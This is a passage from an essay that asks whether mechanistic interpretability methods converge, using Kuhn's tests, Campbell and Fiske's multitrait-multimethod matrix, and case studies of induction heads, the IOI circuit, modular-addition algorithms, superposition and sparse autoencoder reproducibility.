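The results could have clashed, as earlier ones had, so the reasoning isn't circular. The kinetic theory implied that a gas of smooth, rigid, spherical molecules should have a specific heat at constant pressure about 1.67 times its specific heat at constant volume. Experiments gave 1.4, and in 1860 James Clerk Maxwell concluded that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". The chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas found vapour densities for mercury and sulphur that he couldn't reconcile with the atomic theory,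 and by 1836 he wanted to erase the word "atom" from science. Van Fraassen, adapting a condition from the philosopher Clark Glymour, holds that a measurement supports a hypothesis only if some other possible outcome, interpreted with the same theory, would have refuted it.

Perrin's case is an impressive example of convergence, whoever is right about the reality of molecules, because all the procedures were meant to measure the same quantity and any of them could have given a different value. Interpretability has trouble meeting the first condition. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that probes and interventions estimate different quantities. A probe accuracy of 90 per cent and a three-point drop after ablation neither agree nor disagree until researchers use both to answer the same question, such as which components matter for a behaviour.

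### Campbell and Fiske's test

Even when two results are comparable, they may agree for the wrong reason. Psychologists met this problem in personality testing. In a study published in 1934, Kelley and Krey had schoolchildren rate their classmates and take a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test. The ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child more than either trait.

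Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, used this case to argue that researchers should measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero, and more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method, which is a harder requirement to meet. The pattern of correlations among the traits should also be the same for every method.

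Most of the published data that Campbell and Fiske examined failed the harder requirement. In one experiment on animals' drives, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel. That was about as high as either measure's correlation with itself on a retest. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box.

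Campbell and Fiske distinguish this kind of validity from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods. If two SAEs that differ only in their random seed match, the method is reliable, but it may consistently measure the wrong thing. Comparing a probe with a circuit analysis comes closer to testing validity because the two methods have less in common, though independence is always a matter of degree.

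The test can be applied to networks by replacing traits with behaviours and correlations with overlaps between sets of attention heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Suppose researchers use activation patching to pick the 14 heads most important for completing names, as in the Mary and John sentence, and the 14 most important for matching verbs to their subjects. They then pick 14 heads for each behaviour with a second method, which ranks heads by how well a probe can read the relevant property from each head's output. If two of these sets share $k$ heads, their Jaccard index is $k/(28-k)$.

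Chance alone produces some overlap. Let two methods each pick a fraction $p$ of the components at random. A given component is in both sets with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. The expected Jaccard index is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

For sets that each hold 10 per cent of the components, this is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. For sets that each hold half, it is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. (These values are approximate because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages.) An index of 0.33 would therefore be strong agreement between two circuits of the smaller size but no more than chance would produce between two of the larger size. Unequal sizes also limit the index. If a circuit with 10 per cent of the components lies entirely inside one with 40 per cent, the index is only 0.25.

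Here are two invented sets of results for the 14-head example:

| What differs between the two sets of heads | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample of sentences | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The method | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| The behaviour | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Both the method and the behaviour | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Case A passes because the two methods agree about one behaviour far more than one method's results for two behaviours resemble each other. Case B fails, but someone who measured only the overlap between methods could miss this, because 0.12 is more than twice the chance level. If the two behaviours really used mostly the same heads, two sound methods would also overlap heavily across behaviours, and here they reach only 0.08. At least one method must therefore tend to pick the same heads whatever the task.

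The bottom row is also a check on the chance formula, which assumes that every component is equally likely to be picked. If both methods tended to pick heads in late layers, they would score above 0.05 without having found anything specific to the behaviour, but the same bias would also raise the values in the bottom row.

### Testing the methods on random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis picked out parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of places they tested, to show how easily this mistake could happen.

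According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes, SAEs and circuit-finding methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so no explanation of it can describe a learned mechanism. The paper's proposal is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would state which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they score the answers. They would then report their uncertainty and run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If $b$ out of $B$ randomised networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

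$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomised networks, none of which matches the trained one, this is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper's experiments show how much comparing with randomised models can matter. Linear probes trained on 1,000 sentences predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive or negative, and did much better than guessing at every layer. But the test found no significant difference at any layer between their accuracy and that of probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised copies only at the middle layers.

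The other layers can still contain grammar. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the vectors that enter the network, and it survives a pass through random layers. An experiment with place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model, separates what the input vectors contain from what the trained layers add. A probe on the input vectors explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. With randomised layers, the figure fell to 38 per cent by the end of the network, while the trained layers did clearly better. Randomised networks therefore show what training added, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which test the probe itself.

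The same check applies to agreement between methods. If patching and probing also pick overlapping heads in a randomised network, the overlap in the trained one may come from the architecture.

Low overlap is harder to interpret, because two methods can give different results without either being wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a toy network in which two internal nodes, A and B, copy the same input, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so each node alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly when the other is deleted. The circuits {A} and {B} are completely faithful and equally small, yet their Jaccard index is 0.

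Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, when two causes are each enough to produce the effect. Changing one node at a time can show that both nodes matter, which a search for the smallest faithful circuit can't do. With an input of 0, forcing either node to 1 changes the output, so a full explanation has to include both. Researchers therefore need further interventions when circuits disagree, to tell redundancy from error.

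### Measuring consensus from citations

Sociologists have tried to measure agreement among researchers without asking experts who is right. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman did this with citation networks, in which each paper is a node and each citation a link. An algorithm divides the papers into groups that mostly cite their own members. A score called modularity then measures how sharp the division is:

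$$Q = (\text{share of links inside groups}) - (\text{share expected by chance})$$

If two groups have equal numbers of links, chance would put half of all links inside the groups. $Q$ is 0.4 if 90 per cent of links are inside and 0 if only half are, since that is no more than chance would produce. A falling $Q$ over the years suggests that rival groups are merging.

Shwed and Bearman's *Symmetry Is Beautiful* describes three patterns. Research on climate change followed a spiral, in which answers quickly raised new questions in new areas. Research on smoking in the 1950s followed a cycle, returning to old questions. Research on autism and vaccines stayed flat while scientists responded to irrelevant outside criticism.

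That article replies to Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark, who objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that the method treats every citation as a positive tie and a lack of citations as disagreement. This is a serious problem for interpretability. People who work on SAEs may cite probing papers mainly to criticise them, which the measure would count as consensus. It would also count it as conflict when people who study image models and people who study language models rarely cite each other, though the reason may be that their subjects differ. The groups the method finds can also be unstable, since quite different divisions of one network may have nearly the same modularity.

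Citations are still useful for finding the groups in a field, as Kuhn recommended, but finding out whether those groups agree requires reading how papers use the work they cite.

### Observations for and against convergence

These observations would count for convergence:

- Different methods pick overlapping components for the same behaviour, and the overlap is larger than chance, than the overlap in randomised networks, and than one method's overlap across unrelated behaviours.
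- Researchers use a result from one method to predict the effect of an intervention on components that another method picked, and the prediction holds.
- When two methods pick different components, further interventions show that the network has redundant routes.
- Papers from one group build on results from another group and judge them by the same standards.

These would count against it:

- One method gives substantially different explanations of the same network when only the seed or the sample of inputs changes.
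- The components that researchers find depend more on the method than on the behaviour.
- Explanations of trained networks score no better than explanations of randomised ones.
- Groups cite each other mainly to dispute what a feature or a circuit is, and the dispute changes which experiments they accept.

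## Does the field have worked results that others copy?

Kuhn's second test is whether researchers solve new problems by modeling them on an old one. Mechanistic interpretability has four likely candidates for that old problem, all from 2022 and early 2023: induction heads, the circuit for the Mary and John sentence, an algorithm for modular addition, and a toy model of superposition. An exemplar in Kuhn's sense must suggest new puzzles, show people how to approach them, and give a standard for judging the answers.

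### Induction heads

If "Dursley" has already appeared in a story and a language model reads "Durs" again, it will probably predict "leys". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two attention heads in different layers can do this together:

1. At the first "leys", a *previous-token head* in an early layer copies in the information that the token before it was "Durs".
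2. At the second "Durs", an *induction head* in a later layer gives most of its attention to positions marked as coming after "Durs", and so to the first "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" to the output, which raises its score.

The rule works for any tokens, so researchers can test for it with random ones. They give the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it. At each token in the copy, they measure how much a head attends to the token that came next in the original. The rule also fails in a predictable way. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models got worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

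Olsson and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, also proposed that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning*, which they measured as the drop in a model's prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They followed 34 transformers through training. Early on, the drop was below 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it grew to about 0.4 nats, which means the models gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. Single-layer models can't form induction heads, and their in-context learning never improved much.

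Two interventions support the evidence from timing. When the team changed the architecture so that a head could respond directly to a token's predecessor, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. When they removed induction heads from small models without MLP blocks, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run these ablations on their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational.

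Later experiments have supported the mechanism more than the larger claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. For a prompt like "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the task is to name the capital. To find function-vector heads, they took each attention head's average output on prompts with correct examples, inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

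Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks of this kind, but some of those heads also had high function-vector scores. When they spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did much more harm, even when they spared the top induction heads. On the older measure, the drop in error between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights. Much of the conflict therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two different measurements. Olsson and colleagues had noted both meanings and said which one they used.

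In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion weights, but excluded from the training objective every token that it could have predicted by copying an earlier pair of tokens. These made up 31.7 per cent of all tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than an ordinary model's. On 34 tasks that require a model to generate its own answers, it averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the right answer, it did better than the ordinary model, at 22.1 per cent against 15.1. The main results come from a single seed, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has to learn copying before other kinds of in-context learning.

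Induction heads seem essential for some tasks that depend on repeated patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on synthetic sequences and made a model with 3 billion much worse. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small models it covers. Removing only the strongest one had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 family, though this test shows little if other heads can do the same job.

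As an exemplar, the induction head has been most useful as a known component that researchers can look for or test tools on. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) checks a new measure of how heads develop against heads that earlier researchers had identified. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, a family of alternatives to transformers. Researchers agree on a test for whether a head is an induction head, but not on one for how much in-context learning such heads explain. What people learn about how much they explain may also be out of date. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, still presents induction as a mechanism that "underpins much of its in-context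 learning ability".

### The Mary and John circuit

The Mary and John sentence comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues' *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They called the task *indirect object identification*, or IOI, because the model has to name the person who receives something. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences.

To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other routes alone. They found 26 attention heads in seven classes. Five of the classes carry out the task:

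1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* do the same job with the help of *previous-token heads*.
2. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pick up this record and steer the next heads away from "John".
3. *Name-mover heads*, also at "to", therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

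Unlike the name movers, *negative name-mover heads* lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Wang and colleagues found the last class, *backup name-mover heads*, by accident. When they removed all the name movers at once, the score difference between the names fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads had taken over.

They proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ a circuit in it. Let $F(C)$ be the right name's score minus the wrong name's, averaged over examples, when only the heads in $C$ work normally and every other head gives an average output.

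- *Faithfulness*: $F(C)$ should be close to $F(M)$. The values were 3.10 and 3.56, so the circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's performance.
- *Completeness*: the two should stay close after the same damage to both. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, $|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small.
- *Minimality*: for every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ changes the score noticeably.

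Completeness tests whether a circuit includes redundant routes, which it can omit and still be faithful. The IOI circuit did well when the removed set $K$ was random or a whole class of heads, but a search for the most damaging $K$ found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original score difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete explanation.

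The circuit did lead to a useful prediction. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence instead repeated John, the name that already appeared twice, the error rate fell to 0.4 per cent. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also didn't explain the MLP blocks, although the model can't do the task if all of them after the first layer are removed.

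In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence in the same task. Their circuits overlap heavily with the ones from patching, but in GPT-2 small they fall into two clusters, depending on whether the recipient's name comes first or second. Head 9.9, one of Wang's name movers, appears in both clusters with different inputs. When the recipient comes second, several earlier heads mark that name with a signal that an automatic labeller called "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, as Mary does, the signals are vaguer cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160m, the circuits cluster by wording instead. Franco and colleagues call the labels suggestive, because a language model wrote and judged them, but the clusters don't depend on the labels. The 2022 circuit now looks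 like an average over at least two ways that GPT-2 small does the task.

Developers of automated circuit-finding methods often use the 26 published heads of the IOI circuit as an answer key. A method scores lower if it returns any other head, even though the published circuit failed the hardest completeness test in its own paper and the extra head may belong there. A newer problem is that language models may be able to recall the circuit from their training data, which would make asking them to find it a weak test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, including the classes of heads and some of their positions, but attributes the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

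The IOI paper is still a good exemplar in most respects. It provided a problem, a procedure and explicit criteria, and others have since used all three. The criteria are also demanding enough that the paper's own solution fails one of them.

### Modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of all the sums modulo 113. It memorised these quickly but needed about 10,000 passes through the data to be able to do the other sums. This delayed jump is called *grokking*, and the team wanted to find out what the network had learned.

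The network had placed each number at an angle on a circle. For a modulus $P$ and a whole number $k$, the number $a$ gets the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, and the network stores its cosine and sine. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the wrapping takes care of itself. Writing $w$ for $w_k$, the attention and MLP layers compute

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
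$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output matrices then give each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This step needs no further multiplication of inputs, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants that the weights can store. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k = 1$, so that each step is about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975, and 4 has cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The first identity gives 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.97 after rounding. These are the cosine and sine of 2. The scores for all seven answers are:

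| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answer. Adding a second raises the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high on one frequency score lower on the other. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer 0.998 and the right answer 1, so the network needs several. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

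The evidence for this explanation is unusually strong, and nobody has one as complete for the IOI task. A weighted sum of cosines at those five frequencies explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores across all sums and possible answers. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### The clock and the pizza

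Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the *clock* and asked whether every network learns it. They trained two transformers on sums modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which doesn't depend on the input. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of $a$ by those of $b$, which ordinary attention helps it do.

The network with constant attention did something else. It averaged the two points on the circle:

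$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\right]$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for the two inputs. Their average lies inside the circle, along a line set by half the angle of the sum, so pairs with the same answer fall in the same pair of opposite slices. Zhong and colleagues called this the *pizza*. The MLP block then doubles the angle, and the score of answer $c$ becomes

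$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The main nonlinear step is an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLU units because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

The extra factor makes the two algorithms easy to tell apart. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. At $k = 1$ the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both sums. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their average is close to the centre. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Other networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and some didn't use a circle at all.

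This seemed to undercut the hope that networks trained on the same task learn the same solution. But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

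The table above shows the approximate version. The frequency $k = 1$ favours the answers 1, 2 and 3, while $k = 2$ favours 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues found neurons that narrow down the answer this way in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs. Their theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which fits their measurements in all of these networks. A related paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), derives the pizza's disc as a linear projection of a torus, the shape formed by all pairs of points with one from each of two circles.

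Both sides can be right. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to one search algorithm implemented with different data structures. The two still give different scores to 6 + 3, so Zhong's tests can still tell them apart, and the abstract algorithm explains what they have in common. In this small area, researchers have the kind of translation rule that Kuhn's fifth test requires.

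Researchers have also copied the solution for modular addition in the way Huygens copied Galileo's. Earlier researchers had analysed networks that multiply modulo a prime, found that they used all the frequencies at once, and concluded that multiplication must work differently from addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead treats multiplication as addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 is $3^5$ and 4 is $3^4$. Their product is $3^9$, which equals $3^3$, or 6, because powers of 3 repeat every six steps. When the numbers are reordered by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies, as networks that do addition do, and the analysis of addition applies.

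Other attempts to extend the result have had mixed success. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalised the rotations to other mathematical groups, including permutations of lists. According to McCracken and colleagues, a later team reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations and found a different mechanism, based on subsets called cosets. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies Nanda's analysis to an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures, and finds the same trigonometric identities. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines how the MLP block doubles the angle, a step that Zhong and colleagues had checked only by trying every input.

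### Toy Models of Superposition

The fourth candidate is a result about representation. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b)$$

"Toy Models of Superposition" varied how often each feature was active in the input to a small network. When features were usually active, the network kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored them in superposition, in regular arrangements such as five directions forming a pentagon in a plane.

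The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$ and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network could give the whole dimension to the first feature and always guess the second one's average, $p/2$. The expected squared error is then the variance of the second feature, $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it could store the features in opposite directions, as $h = x_1 - x_2$, and read them off as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This is exact unless both are active, when each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, so the expected error is

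$$p^2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

Sharing the dimension gives a lower error than dropping a feature when $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.1$, the error is 0.0033 for sharing and about nine times higher, 0.0308, for dropping a feature.

The toy model gave feature researchers a puzzle (recover the features from the activations) and a reason to look for sparse solutions, as an SAE does, but no way to check the answer in a real network. Elhage and colleagues chose the toy model's features themselves, so they could compare each direction with the truth. Nobody has a list of the true features of GPT-2. A researcher whose SAE returns odd latents can't easily tell whether the SAE is poor, the network has odd features, or there was no definite set of features to find. If there was no definite set, the task may not be a puzzle in Kuhn's sense.

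### Who uses these results, and on which models

Feature and circuit researchers share some of these models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to study the IOI sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong, partly because the findings can be compared with the known circuit. Franco and colleagues, who trace circuits, compare the interpretability of their signals with published scores for SAE latents. Superposition is part of the usual explanation for why circuit researchers don't just use single neurons as nodes.

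Probing researchers fit this pattern less well. None of the four original results depended on a trained probe, and none helps with a prober's main worry, which is whether the network uses the information the probe reads. On that question, probing researchers have their own examples to follow, such as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and the deletion experiments of Elazar and colleagues. They may know the IOI circuit well but have no reason to work from it.

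Some evidence suggests that circuits carry over to other tasks and to larger models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many weights as GPT-2 small. About 78 per cent of the circuit's attention heads overlapped with those for a different task, naming the colour of an object in a list. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna, Yu and Biderman, 2024) followed several circuits through training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The heads that did a job sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and similar algorithms appeared in models of different sizes.

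So the algorithm may be a better guide to a new model than the list of heads. But studying only a small model can miss differences that emerge with scale. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in their smallest model, and a gap appeared only in larger models.

Much of the recent work still uses small models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLP blocks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) redesigns a network around the trigonometric account, with the intention that it skip the memorising stage, but still trains it on sums and products modulo 113. Franco and colleagues include a newer model, Gemma-2 2B, and 31 per cent of its signals passed their test for interpretability, compared with 63 per cent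 in GPT-2 small. Even the 7-billion-parameter model in Yin and Steinhardt's study is small by current standards. Researchers have looked for the same rotations in language models that do ordinary addition, but those models learned arithmetic along with everything else, which makes the mechanism much harder to isolate.

### The complaint that the problems were easy

Wang and colleagues say they chose IOI partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives similar reasons: the right answer is a single token, so it is easy to score, and the sentences vary in controlled ways. Potts thinks the field should study problems that matter instead of "only toy problems meant to illustrate how the methods work".

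Wang and colleagues reply that such tasks are like model organisms in biology, where a detailed study of one species leads to discoveries about others. This is a reasonable defence, and Kuhn would not have objected to easy problems as such. Galileo's problem of a ball rolling down a slope is one of the easiest in mechanics, but it mattered because Huygens and Bernoulli could use his solution on harder problems.

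The field's record of extending worked results to new problems is uneven. The step from modular addition to modular multiplication is a real example, and the reuse of the IOI circuit for coloured objects is a weaker one, but the new problems were about as tidy as the old ones. The comparison with model organisms also doesn't address a selection effect. If researchers pick tasks because they expect to find a neat algorithm, their successes are weak evidence of how often networks have one. Even among networks trained only to add, Zhong and colleagues found some that used neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm, and a model that writes essays has far more room for untidy solutions.

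## Do feature methods find the same features?

Researchers can check whether two SAEs trained in almost the same way learn the same dictionary, even though they have no list of the language model's true features to compare either dictionary with. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is a test of reliability.

### Two SAEs that differ only in their seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on activations from the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160m. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both, so the SAEs differed only in their random starting weights.

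Latents come in no particular order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 30,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose compared latents by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

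That threshold is strict in 768 dimensions, even though it allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. The best match for a direction among 32,768 random ones would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents, a Jaccard index of 0.27. Two SAEs for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, had about 131,000 latents each and shared 30 per cent, an index of 0.18. The share of latents with a match in at least one other SAE rose slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160m, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

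Some unmatched latents seem interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its closest available match in the other SAE was active on small groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the first latent.

The figure depends heavily on the kind of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called it stable if at least 95 per cent of them did and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. Some of their results for different types of SAE:

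| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Variance explained is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable and the worst at reconstruction. Longer training at first reduces the unstable share of a top-k SAE, which levels off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. Earlier reports that GPT-2 SAEs share over 90 per cent of their latents were based on smaller ReLU dictionaries.

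Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They report a consistency of 0.80 for top-k SAEs on Pythia-160m, but this is not the share of latents that match. It is the average similarity across the best one-to-one pairing:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos(a_i, a'_{\sigma(i)})\right|$$

Here $a_i$ is a latent's direction in one SAE and $a'_{\sigma(i)}$ is its partner's direction in the other. An average of 0.80 could come from 70 per cent of pairs at 0.98 and the rest at 0.38. In one of Song and colleagues' comparisons, 83 per cent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so most of the dictionary recurred in some form, but about 2,700 pairs fell below that. They chose the settings for each type of SAE that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what a researcher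 would get by default. The few latents that were active most often averaged 0.96, and the rarest averaged 0.51.

There is also a theoretical reason to hope that top-k SAEs can find the same features. If every activation is a sum of at most $k$ directions from one fixed dictionary, then, under some further conditions on the dictionary and the data, any top-k SAE that reconstructs the activations perfectly must find that dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries. On artificial data, top-k SAEs with as many latents as there were true features came close, with an average similarity to the true features of 0.97.

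When Song and colleagues used 160 latents for 80 true features, the SAEs' similarity to the true features was still 0.95, but the similarity between two SAEs fell to 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature, and each run learned different ones. So although low agreement between seeds is a warning, it doesn't by itself show that the latents are wrong.

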